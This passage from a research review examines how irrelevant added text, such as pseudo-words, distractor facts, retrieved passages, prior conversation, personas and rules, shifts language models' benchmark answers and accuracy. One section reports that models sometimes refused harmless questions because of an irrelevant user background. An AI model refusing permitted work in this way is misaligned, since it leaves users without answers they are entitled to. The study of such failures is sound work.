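Grading can also cause false flips. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) reports that much of the apparent sensitivity to prompt wording came from rigid answer matching and shrank substantially when a language model did the grading. Zhang and colleagues already used a model grader, but that adds its own uncertainty. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications because they left out variation from choices such as the judge model and its prompt. Those applications concerned safety and political ideology, where judgments are harder than comparing a final answer with an answer key, so the problem is probably smaller here.

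### Which questions change

Different models changed on different questions. The correlation between any two models' per-question changes was close to 0. Noise can't explain this, because on MMLU-Pro a true correlation of 0.30 would still have measured at least 0.22. There is therefore no single list of fragile questions to remove from a benchmark. Even two versions of the same model can change on different questions. For Gemma, Google's family of open models, the correlation between the base version and the version with further training was 0.01.

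A model's uncertainty weakly predicts how much added text will change its answers. GPT-5.4's answers tended to change more on questions that it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong without added text. The correlation was 0.21, and noise would have limited even a perfect relationship to about 0.43. But uncertainty barely predicted whether the answers would get better or worse.

With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 answered one question correctly only without pseudo-words and another correctly only with them. The first question asked for 22 / 2 + 9, and both replies opened with 19. Without pseudo-words, the model worked out 20 in its explanation and switched to the correct option, but with them its explanation added 11 and 9 to make 19. The second question asked which of several vowels has no vertical axis of symmetry. The model chose Z, which isn't a vowel, without pseudo-words and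 correctly chose E with them.

Gains come close to balancing losses even though a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question can change to another wrong option. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found the same balance when they compressed older models to save memory. They attribute it to the margin between the probabilities of a model's first and second choices. This margin is usually smaller when the first choice is wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more easily than right ones. In one compressed version of Llama 2 70B, 13.2% of the wrong answers on MMLU changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones. Changed wrong answers also landed on the correct option somewhat more often than chance would predict.

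This balance is only a tendency, and it depends on how many questions the model initially gets wrong. A model that already gets 95% right has few left to gain. The balance can also occur without made-up words or compression. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), models judged portraits after receiving different sets of labeled examples. The overall scores of Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-flash hardly changed, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, although 29% and 32% of their answers flipped.

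However, a stable average does not always hide large changes on individual tasks. Chen and colleagues tried four rewordings of their tool-calling tasks, and each model's average accuracy stayed within about two points. For Gemini-3.5-flash, the standard deviation of the per-task differences was 16 to 21 points between wordings and 11 points between reruns with the same wording, so the wording did affect results on individual tasks. For Llama-3.3-70B, the two figures were about the same.

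### Kind and length of text

Pseudo-words make a clean test because they share almost nothing with the question or its answer, but products don't put 10,000 tokens of them in a prompt. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried three other kinds of text on MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA: random word pieces, ordinary web pages, and a conversation in which the model had already answered 20 other questions from the same benchmark. All three produced instability, and the conversation gave the highest INS on both benchmarks, perhaps because it is the most similar to the question being asked.

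The ranking by WTD was less consistent. Of the four kinds of text, pseudo-words did the most damage to the worst-affected questions on MMLU-Pro and the least on SimpleQA. The kinds of text also differed in which questions they affected. The changes they caused had an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA, so a test with pseudo-words gives only a rough idea of which questions a web page would affect. Unlike the customer-service page, none of the four kinds is a set of rules for the model to follow, so the experiment doesn't show what effect irrelevant instructions would have.

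The researchers also cut the pseudo-word text to 1,000, 100 and 10 tokens. Even 10 tokens, only a few words, caused measurable INS and WTD. More text generally made both worse, but the WTD of GPT-5.5 stopped rising after 100 tokens, while that of GPT-5.4 was still rising at 10,000.

The length of the added text also affected which questions changed. For GPT-5.4, the changes from adding 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those from adding 100 tokens, but 0.08 with those from adding 10,000. A developer who tests a short system prompt and later lengthens it can't assume that questions unaffected by the short version will stay unaffected.

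### Reasoning before answering

Most of the eight models answered without reasoning first, which probably makes the main results worse than they would be for a product that reasons by default. In the arithmetic example the model committed itself to 19 before doing the sum. GPT-4.1 has no built-in reasoning, so the researchers tested it with and without an instruction to think step by step:

| Benchmark | INS, brief explanation | INS, step by step | WTD, brief explanation | WTD, step by step |
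|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 4.3% | 1.3% | 19.7% | 6.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 5.6% | 2.3% | 22.7% | 3.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1.0% | 0.8% | 5.4% | 4.8% |
| SimpleQA Verified | 3.1% | 1.7% | 11.8% | 7.6% |

WTD fell by two thirds or more on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond but by only about a third on SimpleQA. This may be because working through a problem lets the model catch a calculation error but not recover a forgotten fact.

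Moving GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to low effort sharply reduced both measures and nearly closed the gap with GPT-5.5. Raising effort further had less effect, and WTD did not fall between medium and high for either model. In a sample of GPT-5.4's remaining errors at high effort, calculation mistakes had almost disappeared, but the model still sometimes solved a different problem from the one asked or applied the wrong rule. The pseudo-words also shortened gpt-oss-120b's reasoning at high effort from an average of 2,041 tokens to 1,631, but made GPT-5.4's slightly longer.

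Turning on a model's reasoning can itself improve some answers and worsen others. When Faghih and colleagues did this in six sizes of Qwen3, accuracy on MMLU fell by an average of only 3.0 points. But across different wordings of each question, the models succeeded more often on 25% of questions and less often on 32%. An experimenter who compares a reasoning model with a non-reasoning one therefore needs a separate baseline for each.

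### When the instability appears in training

To see where the instability comes from, Zhang and colleagues tested Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers release saved copies from throughout training. They used 500 questions from the original MMLU and 1,000 tokens of pseudo-words. They measured the probability that the model gave to the correct letter rather than sampling answers, so the results had no sampling noise to correct for.

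INS and WTD gradually appeared during pretraining, as the 7-billion-parameter model learned to answer the questions at all. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, changed baseline accuracy only modestly but raised instability substantially. The next stage, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies, raised accuracy and instability together. Two other open models were also less stable after such further training:

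| Model | Accuracy | INS | WTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, base version | 72.5% | 3.7% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after further training | 73.8% | 6.3% | 21.3% |
| Gemma-4-12B, base version | 58.5% | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B, after further training | 78.5% | 8.4% | 40.7% |

Some of the increase may reflect the model's greater confidence. If further training leads a model to put nearly all its probability on one answer letter, a change of answer moves the measured score more than it would for a less certain model.

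The choice of training data may also affect WTD. Two training runs started from the same copy of Olmo 3, which had a WTD of 17.7%. A data mixture centered on questions and answers raised WTD to 20.0%, and one centered on mathematics and code lowered it to 16.1%. Both raised accuracy from 25%, the level expected from guessing, to between 43% and 45%. With only one run per mixture, this evidence is suggestive at best.

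By contrast, *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) argues that consistency comes mainly from competence at a particular task and tends to rise as models approach the top score on a benchmark. Both findings could be true. The open models in Zhang and colleagues' training comparisons scored well below 100% on MMLU, so they may not have reached the range where better performance brings consistency.

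## Irrelevant facts in problems, retrieved passages and earlier conversation

Unlike pseudo-words, the added text in ordinary prompts often contains material that a model could wrongly treat as part of the question, such as numbers about another person, a passage on the same subject or a question from earlier in the conversation. An early test of such material added single sentences to arithmetic problems.

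### One extra sentence in an arithmetic problem

GSM-IC (Grade-School Math with Irrelevant Context), a 2023 test set by Shi and colleagues, adds irrelevant sentences to math problems. In one problem, Jeanne has 5 tickets and wants to go on three rides that cost 5, 4 and 4 tickets, so she needs 8 more. The researchers built the added sentences from templates and varied three features. The topic could be close to the problem, such as riding to the bus station, or unrelated, such as a shoe size. The person could be "Jeanne's neighbor" or a stranger called Jack. The number could be similar in size to those in the problem or differ from all of them by more than a factor of ten.

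They tested an early OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, on 4,000 of these problems, with one worked example in the prompt. Its accuracy fell from 95.0% on the 100 original problems to 72.4%, and the loss depended on the sentence:

| Feature of the added sentence | Close to the problem | Far from the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 63.1% | 80.7% |
| Person | 68.3% | 76.6% |
| Size of the number | 70.2% | 74.6% |

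The topic of the added sentence mattered most, and the size of the number in it mattered least. The errors also took different forms. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months, so she spends $48 a year. The added sentence states that her neighbor buys shampoo and moisturizer every 10 months. With one prompting method, the model applied the neighbor's 10 months to Maria's soap and reached $960. With another, it did not use the 10 but counted one bar a month, which gave $96.

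The overall drop probably overstates how much irrelevant facts lower accuracy. Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved, whereas the same model and prompt scored about 60% on a wider set of GSM8K problems. Selecting solvable problems left little room for gains to offset losses. Adding a control sentence that only repeated part of the problem would have shown how much of the drop came from this selection. The comparison between close and distant topics is more reliable because both kinds of problem came from the same selected set.

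### More distractors and longer solutions

GSM-IC added one distractor at a time. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* introduced the GSM-DC test set, which adds 1 to 15 distractors and varies the solution length from two to five steps. One problem is to find how many meat markets a campus has, with facts about irrelevant supermarkets mixed in with the useful ones.

The main measure, step accuracy, is the percentage of solutions in which every equation is correct and uses quantities the solution has already defined. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Each figure comes from 100 problems. If the one-distractor and fifteen-distractor problems were separate sets, the 95% interval for Grok-3-Beta's drop is about 12 to 36 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

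Despite these low scores, final-answer accuracy, the only measure used in benchmarks such as GSM8K, stayed relatively high, although it also declined. The problems also use unusual arithmetic in which only the remainder after division by 5 matters, so 4 × 4 equals 1. This may have lowered every score, including those for problems with a single distractor.

Adding distractors did more harm on problems that took more steps to solve. The paper models the error rate as proportional to *m*^δ for *m* distractors. For Grok-3-Beta, δ rose from 0.11 on two-step problems to 0.49 on five-step ones. But the formula fits the figures above poorly. An exponent of 0.49 would make errors 3.8 times as common with fifteen distractors as with one, but Grok-3-Beta's error rate rose only from 57% to 81%, a factor of 1.4. GSM-DC also has no length-matched control, and fifteen distractors make a problem much longer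 than one does.

### Four kinds of added text

Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (2025), in *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*, compared four kinds of added text on GSM8K. In one question, Claire eats a three-egg omelet every morning, and the model has to work out how many dozens of eggs she eats in four weeks. The three MIT researchers tested 13 models, nearly all of them from 2024, and found these average losses:

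| Added text | Example | Amount | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant documents | Wikipedia pages, financial statements, news | Up to 90% of the context window | 55.9 points |
| Odd instruction | "Add the name of a color before every adjective." | One or two sentences | 8.5 points |
| Unneeded detail | Claire is a fitness enthusiast | A few sentences | 7.0 points |
| Odd instruction and unneeded detail | Both of the above | A few sentences | 12.9 points |

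The first row differs from the others in so many ways that the table can't be used to rank the four kinds of text. The documents were thousands of times longer than the instructions in some models' prompts. This unrelated text came after the question, and the prompt falsely introduced it as context that the model might find useful.

The documents stopped many models from answering. In that condition, models gave no answer about 30% of the time, often because they got stuck repeating themselves. One model, asked how many apps Travis has on his tablet, wrote about military medals and the International Date Line until it reached its output limit. Llama-3.1-8B never answered. The prompts were meant to leave a tenth of the context window free for the reply, so a lack of room alone does not explain the missing answers. Missing answers can account for at most about 30 of the 56 points, and wrong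 answers must account for the rest.

The 55.9-point average covers only ten models, because limits on Anthropic's API kept the three Claude models out of this condition. Two OpenAI models included in that average had very different results. GPT-4o lost 35 of its 56 questions, while o1-preview, the only reasoning model in the experiment, lost two.

The combined condition paired the odd instruction with the unneeded detail and included none of the irrelevant documents, so it did not test mixed context. By the removal test, Claire's interest in fitness is as irrelevant as a news article. The combined loss was larger than either separate loss but smaller than their sum of 15.5 points.

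The smaller losses are also uncertain because the researchers drew a new random sample of 56 questions for each experiment, which made each question worth 1.8 points, and usually ran each prompt only once. Each model also wrote its own unneeded details, so a weak model may have garbled the problem before trying to solve it.

### Random passages and the "power of noise"

In *The Power of Noise* (2024), Cuconasu and colleagues gave models questions that people had typed into Google, together with a Wikipedia passage containing the answer. They reported that adding randomly chosen passages sometimes raised accuracy, by up to about 35%, while adding passages on the same subject that didn't contain the answer lowered it.

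*The Powerless Noise*, published in July 2026, first repeated the experiment with the same models and found the same pattern. When the passage with the answer stood directly before the question, Llama 2's accuracy rose from 56.5% with no extra passages to 58.7% with 14 random ones. The accuracy of MPT, another old model, rose from 18.1% with no extra passages to 26.8% with six random ones.

The researchers then looked at the wrong answers. The original prompt asked for at most five tokens and told the model to write "NO-RES" if no document contained the answer, and the software cut off every reply after 15 tokens. Many of the wrong replies broke off too early or said "NO-RES" although the answer was in the prompt. Without extra passages, Llama 3 instead usually returned a blank line with a note about the five-token limit, and it scored only 14.6%. Adding twelve random passages largely stopped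 this and raised its score to 68.7%. The score rose because the original prompt had made the baseline artificially low, not because the passages helped the model find the answer.

The corrected version used each model's chat template, dropped both the five-token limit and the "NO-RES" rule, and allowed replies of 100 tokens:

| Model | Original prompt, no extra passages | Original prompt, 14 random passages | Corrected prompt, no extra passages | Corrected prompt, 14 random passages |
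|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.9% | 61.0% | 81.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3 | 14.6% | 67.9% | 87.0% | 85.1% |
| Mistral | 75.9% | 72.4% | 85.7% | 84.4% |
| Falcon3 | 71.3% | 68.6% | 85.7% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 59.6% | 52.3% | 87.1% | 86.8% |

(Llama 2 scored higher here than in the repeat of the original experiment because the researchers no longer compressed the model.)

With the corrected prompt, random passages lowered every model's score slightly. With a second corrected wording, Qwen2.5 still gained 2.2 points while the other four models lost accuracy, so random passages may still help slightly in particular cases. All five are small models from 2023 and 2024. But when added text appears to help a newer model, researchers should also check whether the baseline is failing for some unrelated reason.

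### Passages on the right subject

The same experiment shows why developers worry more about near-topic passages than random ones, which a search is much less likely to return. With the original prompt and the answer directly before the question, Llama 2 scored 55.9% when ten random passages were added, close to its baseline of 56.5%. Adding ten near-topic passages without the answer instead lowered its score to 37.1%. The flawed prompt makes the exact scores unreliable, but both kinds of passage were tested with it.

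Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, made a similar comparison with reasoning models, which had mostly come out in 2025. They used 2,766 questions from 11 benchmarks and added random documents, an unrelated conversation or near-topic text. The retrieval benchmarks already included near-topic passages. For the other benchmarks, Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote text that resembled each question but was no help in answering it, and the researchers removed any text that changed or revealed the answer. These are some of the results for Gemini-2.5-Pro:

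| Benchmark | Nothing added | Random documents | Unrelated conversation | Near-topic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (facts from several passages) | 87.3% | 85.0% | 84.9% | 37.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 84.4% | 72.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| AIME 2025 (competition math) | 87.7% | 81.3% | 83.3% | 83.2% |
| TauBench Retail (customer service with tools) | 74.8% | 70.4% | 40.0% | 25.2% |

The paper reports average losses of 9.0% for random documents, 19.6% for conversation and 38.3% for near-topic text. These are relative losses in a harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to the lowest scores. Gemini-2.5-Pro's ordinary average over the 11 benchmarks falls from about 80% to 74%, 67% and 57%, which are smaller losses in the same order.

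Near-topic text did not always lower scores the most. It was no worse than random documents for Gemini-2.5-Pro on AIME, perhaps because the text added to that benchmark was much shorter than the other distractors, most of which had more than 12,000 tokens. On MultihopRAG, another retrieval benchmark, random documents reduced DeepSeek-R1's score from 70.0% to 41.0%, while near-topic passages reduced it only to 63.3%.

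Lee and colleagues also sorted the distractors by how similar in meaning they were to the question. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote more reasoning. Longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning, so the models were probably spending the extra effort on text that looked useful. Text may need to share more than a broad field with the question to have this effect. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) placed 64,000 tokens of either Shakespeare's plays or mathematical lemmas and proofs before olympiad problems. The open model gpt-oss-120b scored 73.8% on the problems alone, 64.0% after Shakespeare and 63.5% after the lemmas. Qwen3.5-27B also scored almost the same with both. Unlike Lee and colleagues, who matched their near-topic text to each question, Rodionov and colleagues did not choose the lemmas to match each problem.

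### Questions earlier in the conversation

Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context*, tested six models of the GPT-4o generation by placing up to 64,000 tokens of earlier conversation before questions from GPQA Diamond. The conversation consisted of other questions with their answers, on science and math in the same-domain condition and on subjects such as history, law and philosophy in the cross-domain condition. The answers came from the benchmark's key, so the models did not see their own mistakes.

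The researchers also varied the position of the task instructions, which specified the form of the answer. The instructions either stood only at the start of the conversation or appeared again just before the final question. These are the scores with 64,000 tokens:

| Model | No conversation | Same domain, instructions at start | Same domain, instructions repeated | Cross-domain, instructions at start | Cross-domain, instructions repeated |
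|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.4% | 44.1% | 48.3% | 35.5% | 51.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 54.5% | 47.3% | 55.2% | 46.0% | 53.4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 41.2% | 38.0% | 37.5% | 19.0% | 36.2% |
| Gemini Flash | 47.6% | 34.0% | 47.5% | 12.8% | 43.8% |

Hankache and colleagues emphasize Gemini Flash's fall from 47.6% to 12.8%, a relative loss of 73%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so a loss of scientific knowledge can't fully explain the drop. They read the replies and found that the main cause was formatting that the scoring program couldn't read. Repeating the instructions raised the score to 43.8%. The cross-domain conversation therefore harmed the model's ability to answer much less than the first result suggests.

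Some loss remained even when the instructions came last. In another condition, the earlier text was real chats between people and chatbots, and the instructions were always next to the final question. Over the two longest versions, average accuracy fell by 3.5% to 13% of the baseline, depending on the model. Most of that loss appeared by 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. Each company's larger model was not consistently more stable than its smaller one.

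Lee and colleagues' results suggest that irrelevant context can lower scores more when a model has to carry out a task. In TauBench Retail, the model acts as a shop's customer-service agent and uses tools to look up and change orders. An unrelated conversation lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score by almost 35 points on this benchmark, compared with about 12 on GPQA Diamond. The conversations were longer than the other kinds of distractor, so the comparison with random documents is not entirely fair.

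### Irrelevant text beside an image

*When Irrelevant Text Matters* tested four open models, released between 2023 and 2025, on four benchmarks of yes-or-no questions about images, such as whether an object was present. The researchers added a random Wikipedia passage, either on its own or introduced by the words "The following caption is possibly related to the image".

The introduction had its largest effect on Qwen2-VL-7B. On the MME benchmark, the plain passage changed 4.3% of its answers and left its accuracy almost the same, at 87.8% compared with 87.6%. With the introduction, 42.0% of its answers changed and accuracy fell to 60.1%. Almost all the changes were from "yes" to "no". The model may have treated the passage as a real caption and answered "no" about things in the image that the passage left out.

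The introduction had less effect on other models. For InternVL3, the share of changed answers on MME was 7.8% without the introduction and 7.9% with it. Across the 16 pairs of model and benchmark, the introduction increased the number of changed answers in 12, reduced it in three and made no difference in one. Even where the introduction had little effect, the plain passage could change many answers while barely changing average accuracy, as Zhang and colleagues found with pseudo-words. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on MME rose by 0.1 points, although 9.0% of its answers changed.

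The paper also gives a simple formula for which answers change. It defines a model's margin as the logarithm of its probability for "yes" minus the logarithm of its probability for "no", so a positive margin means "yes". If *m*₀ is the margin without the passage, the margin with it is approximately

*m*ᶜ ≈ *a* · *m*₀ + *b*

For LLaVA-1.5 on POPE, a benchmark about which objects are in an image, *a* is 0.55 and *b* is −1.05, and the line explains 90% of the variation in the new margins. The new margin is zero when *m*₀ is 1.05 / 0.55, or about 1.9, which corresponds to an 87% probability of "yes". The passage therefore tends to turn a "yes" into a "no" if the model originally gave "yes" a probability below 87%. With the misleading introduction, *a* is usually smaller, so the original probability has to be even higher for the answer to stay "yes".

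### Which losses remain in newer reasoning models

Rodionov and colleagues tested five newer reasoning models on two sets of hard questions. In the long-text condition, the 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare, labelled "Old data", came before the question. In the conversation condition, the model had already answered one unrelated problem. Every user message repeated the instructions on how to give the answer, so the formatting problem in Hankache and colleagues' experiment is less likely here.

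| Model | Olympiad math, alone | After Shakespeare | After another problem | GPQA Diamond, alone | After Shakespeare | After another problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 80.3% | 82.5% | 89.6% | 89.6% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 72.8% | 81.6% | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 67.0% | 85.1% | 82.1% | 83.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 69.3% | 78.3% | 57.6% | 72.5% |
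| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 71.0% | 84.1% | 82.6% | 78.5% |

Losses of two or three points could be due to chance, particularly on GPQA Diamond, which has only 198 questions. If so, Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate of the five models, was barely affected by either kind of text. The other four each lost more than five points in at least one condition. The losses also depended on the task. With Shakespeare added, gpt-oss-120b lost 21 points on GPQA Diamond but only one on a set of programming problems, where the added text had to be shorter.

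None of these results comes close to the 56-point average loss in the MIT experiment. Better models probably explain part of the difference, since o1-preview had already lost very little in that experiment. The conditions were also easier. Rodionov and colleagues put the question last and labeled the irrelevant text as old, while the MIT researchers put the question first and described the documents as possibly useful.

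For 30 of the olympiad problems, Rodionov and colleagues sampled 50 answers from Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b with and without Shakespeare. Most of the loss fell on the problems that the models found moderately or very difficult. If a model already answers nearly all of a benchmark correctly, irrelevant text may therefore change its score little, even if the same text would cause errors on harder work.

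Small reasoning models can still fail on arithmetic problems like those in GSM-IC. *DAGGER* (2026) added distractors to math problems in Bengali, and reasoning models lost 14.2 to 19.9 points while using about five times as many tokens as ordinary models. Facts about other people or things connected to the main one caused the most errors, much as the fact about Jeanne's neighbor did in 2023. Qwen3-8B had the highest accuracy of the models tested, at 71.4%. These results are weak evidence about larger models or about problems in English.

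A second problem in the same prompt can lower a model's accuracy more than text the model can ignore. When Rodionov and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to solve two independent olympiad problems in one reply, its accuracy fell from 82.8% to 67.0%. It scored only 68.3% even on the first problem of each pair. On GPQA Diamond, pairing problems in the same way lowered its accuracy by just 0.2 points. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) also found that open models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters became less accurate on later problems when they solved several in a row.

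## Irrelevant instructions, personas and rules

An irrelevant instruction is harder for a model to ignore than an irrelevant fact, because developers train models to act on instructions. Neumann and colleagues explain that this training is also meant to make models keep following a system prompt across interactions.

If this training explains the effect, models with more of it should react more strongly to instructions that don't help. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) found this pattern in six models. The more heavily developers had optimized a model to follow system prompts, the more accuracy it lost on MMLU when told to act as an expert. The more heavily optimized models also gained the most from a persona meant to make them refuse harmful requests. This is only weak evidence about the cause, because there were just six models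 and they differ in many other ways.

A model also has to judge whether an instruction applies to the task at all. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, tested this with a problem that has a known best answer. The model sees a few numbers and predicts the next one. The prompt includes a description of where the mean of the numbers probably lies and gives a 10% chance that the description is wrong. The best strategy is to trust the description until the numbers contradict it, which makes the description as useful as 5.0 extra numbers. It is only as useful as 0.3 extra numbers to a predictor that never revises its trust. With reasoning on, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 got the full benefit, and Claude Haiku 5.5 got about two thirds of it. With reasoning off, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 got a benefit of only about one extra number. Recent models can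 therefore discount a mistaken description if they reason first, at least when the prompt includes the probability that it is wrong, which ordinary system prompts rarely do.

### Format, length and reasoning

An irrelevant instruction can cost a model the mark on the clip question in three ways:

- Format: a rule to write all numbers as words produces "seventy-two", and the grading program finds no 72.
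- Length: a rule to open every reply with the full returns policy uses up the allowed tokens, and the reply stops before the answer.
- Reasoning: the model takes the 50 from the refund rule as the number of clips sold in April, adds half of it and answers 75.

All three lower the score by the same amount, but only the last is an error in solving the problem. A researcher can separate them by saving the full replies and grading them again, either by hand or with a second language model that accepts any wording of the correct answer. The next step is to repeat the experiment with a higher limit on reply length. Suppose the rules lower a model's score by ten points:

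| Grading and reply limit | Baseline | With rules | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original program, original limit | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Tolerant grading, original limit | 81% | 76% | 5 points |
| Tolerant grading, higher limit | 82% | 80% | 2 points |

In these invented results, format accounts for five points of the loss, length for three, and either the model's reasoning or noise for the last two. The baseline needs regrading too, because a rigid grading program also marks some correct answers wrong when nothing has been added to the prompt. *Flaw or Artifact?*, which covered seven models, six benchmarks and twelve prompt templates, gives good reason to check the grading first.

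A higher limit won't help if the rules lead the model to reason less, so the researcher should also compare the length of the reasoning in both conditions. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) records accuracy and output length when several tasks share one prompt. For a given model, largely the same tasks lost accuracy whether the prompt held few tasks or many, but the affected tasks differed between models. A task that stays accurate in a multi-task prompt on one model may therefore lose accuracy on another.

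### Matching, mismatched and irrelevant personas

Personas are convenient for studying relevance because a researcher can change the field of expertise and leave the rest of the sentence alone. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models from 2024 on 27 tasks, including GSM8K and the subjects of MMLU-Pro. Some personas were experts in the question's subject, a related subject or an unrelated one. Irrelevant personas had only a name, such as Gustavo, or a favorite color.

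Experts that matched the task raised accuracy or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. How closely the expert matched the task made little difference. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.2 points with each step from an unrelated expert to a related one to a matching one, so on algebra problems an algebra expert would gain only about 0.4 points over a law expert. Specialization helped slightly more, raising accuracy by 0.8 points for each step from a broad field to a narrow one.

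Giving the persona a name or a color significantly changed accuracy on 14% to 59% of the tasks, depending on the model and on which of the two was added. The largest drops were almost 30 points. These figures compare the baseline with the worst of twelve names or six colors, so they overstate the typical effect. However, a regression that included every name and color also found significant drops on average. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones. The researchers extracted answers by matching text patterns, so some of the drops may come from correct answers that were missed because of their format.

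Hu and colleagues found a larger drop in accuracy with expert personas on MMLU, from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with the shortest expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. Results were more mixed on MT-Bench, where a language model rates open-ended replies out of 10. Long matching personas raised the rating by 0.65 for extracting information from a text but lowered it by 0.65 for coding. Hu and colleagues suggest that personas help with style and structure, which models learn late in training, but interfere with recalling facts learned earlier.

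In one of their examples, the question is how likely two dice are to total at least 3. Without a persona, Mistral-7B correctly reasoned that only one of the 36 outcomes falls short, so the probability is 35/36. With a math-expert persona, it counted nine such outcomes. The persona matched the question, but the resulting answer would be wrong under any grading method.

The benefit of a matching persona also depended on the model. For Qwen2.5-7B, a matching expert usually worked better than a randomly chosen persona. For two models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, almost any persona improved ratings for reasoning, coding and science, and a matching one had no clear advantage. The researchers think this is because the extra context strengthens the models' reasoning. Adding neutral text of the same length would test that explanation directly. All these models date from early 2025 or before,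 so the size of the effects may differ in newer models.

A persona can also describe the user. *Who's Asking?* (2025) examined 2,000 cases in which adding a user background that did not fit the question changed whether the model answered correctly. In 65 of them the model refused a harmless question because of who seemed to be asking, and in 33 it turned to ethical issues in the user's field. In another 35 it took the user's identity as its own. Even a lenient grader cannot find an answer in a refusal, so researchers should count refusals separately.

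Personas can also make a model worse at following other instructions. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) tested the same tasks with and without a persona, adding one to three constraints that a program can check. The persona reduced compliance most for constraints that competed with the role. For example, a strict word limit would compete with the role of a talkative storyteller.

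### Rules that a correct answer already follows

An added rule might lower accuracy simply because it makes the task harder. To rule this out, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, took the rules from the model's own correct answers. They kept only the tasks a model had solved and derived five constraints from each solution, one each on length, keywords, style, method and structure. If a correct solution used three paragraphs, for example, the new prompt could require three paragraphs. They then gave the model the same task again with the constraints attached, so it had already shown that it could solve the task while meeting all of them.

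The table gives the share of previously solved tasks that the larger models still solved. The second column gives their scores on IFEval, a common test of whether replies follow checkable instructions.

| Model | IFEval | Math | Questions needing several facts | Code | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.5% | 96.7% | 85.0% | 92.6% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.0% | 97.8% | 83.2% | 84.7% | 88.5% |
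| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 92.5% | 94.8% | 77.4% | 90.1% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.9% | 84.5% | 73.0% | 86.6% | 81.4% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 88.8% | 80.7% | 74.5% | 74.8% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.9% | 94.3% | 83.6% | 50.8% | 76.3% |

Starting only from solved tasks exaggerates the losses, as it did in GSM-IC. The researchers also reworded the math problems to be as long as the constrained versions, without adding any constraint. Six smaller models solved an average of 94.6% of the reworded problems, compared with 89.4% of the constrained ones. The researchers call the loss from rewording negligible, but it is about half of the total, so the constraints themselves lowered these models' math scores by about five points rather than ten. The code tasks had no such control, and five of the six models in the table had the same original accuracy on them, 77.1%. This suggests a ceiling in the test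 or an error in the baseline, so the code results deserve some caution.

Relevance did not clearly determine which constraints did the most harm. The researchers tested 15 smaller models with one added constraint at a time. With a constraint on method, which might help them find the answer, the models still solved 84.1% of the tasks they had solved without it. They still solved 77.2% with a constraint on length and 85.0% with one on structure, although both are irrelevant to the answer.

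Another test raised the number of required keywords in math solutions from one to sixteen. On average, eight models met more than 94% of the keyword requirements but solved only 84% of the problems they had solved before. Most of the drop in accuracy came with the first five keywords.

Qi and colleagues also used a language model to regrade wrong math answers, separating format errors from reasoning errors. Models that answered directly made more reasoning errors, while models that reasoned step by step more often reached the right solution but left out something the task required, such as a unit. Better grading would mark some of those answers correct, but not the ones that were really incomplete.

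Newer models also lose accuracy when a prompt adds requirements. *SciMIF* (2026), a benchmark of science questions with images, tests models with and without extra requirements in the questions. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B were more accurate without them in most fields. Some of the requirements may make the questions harder, though, so this result is weaker evidence about irrelevant rules than Qi and colleagues' experiment is.

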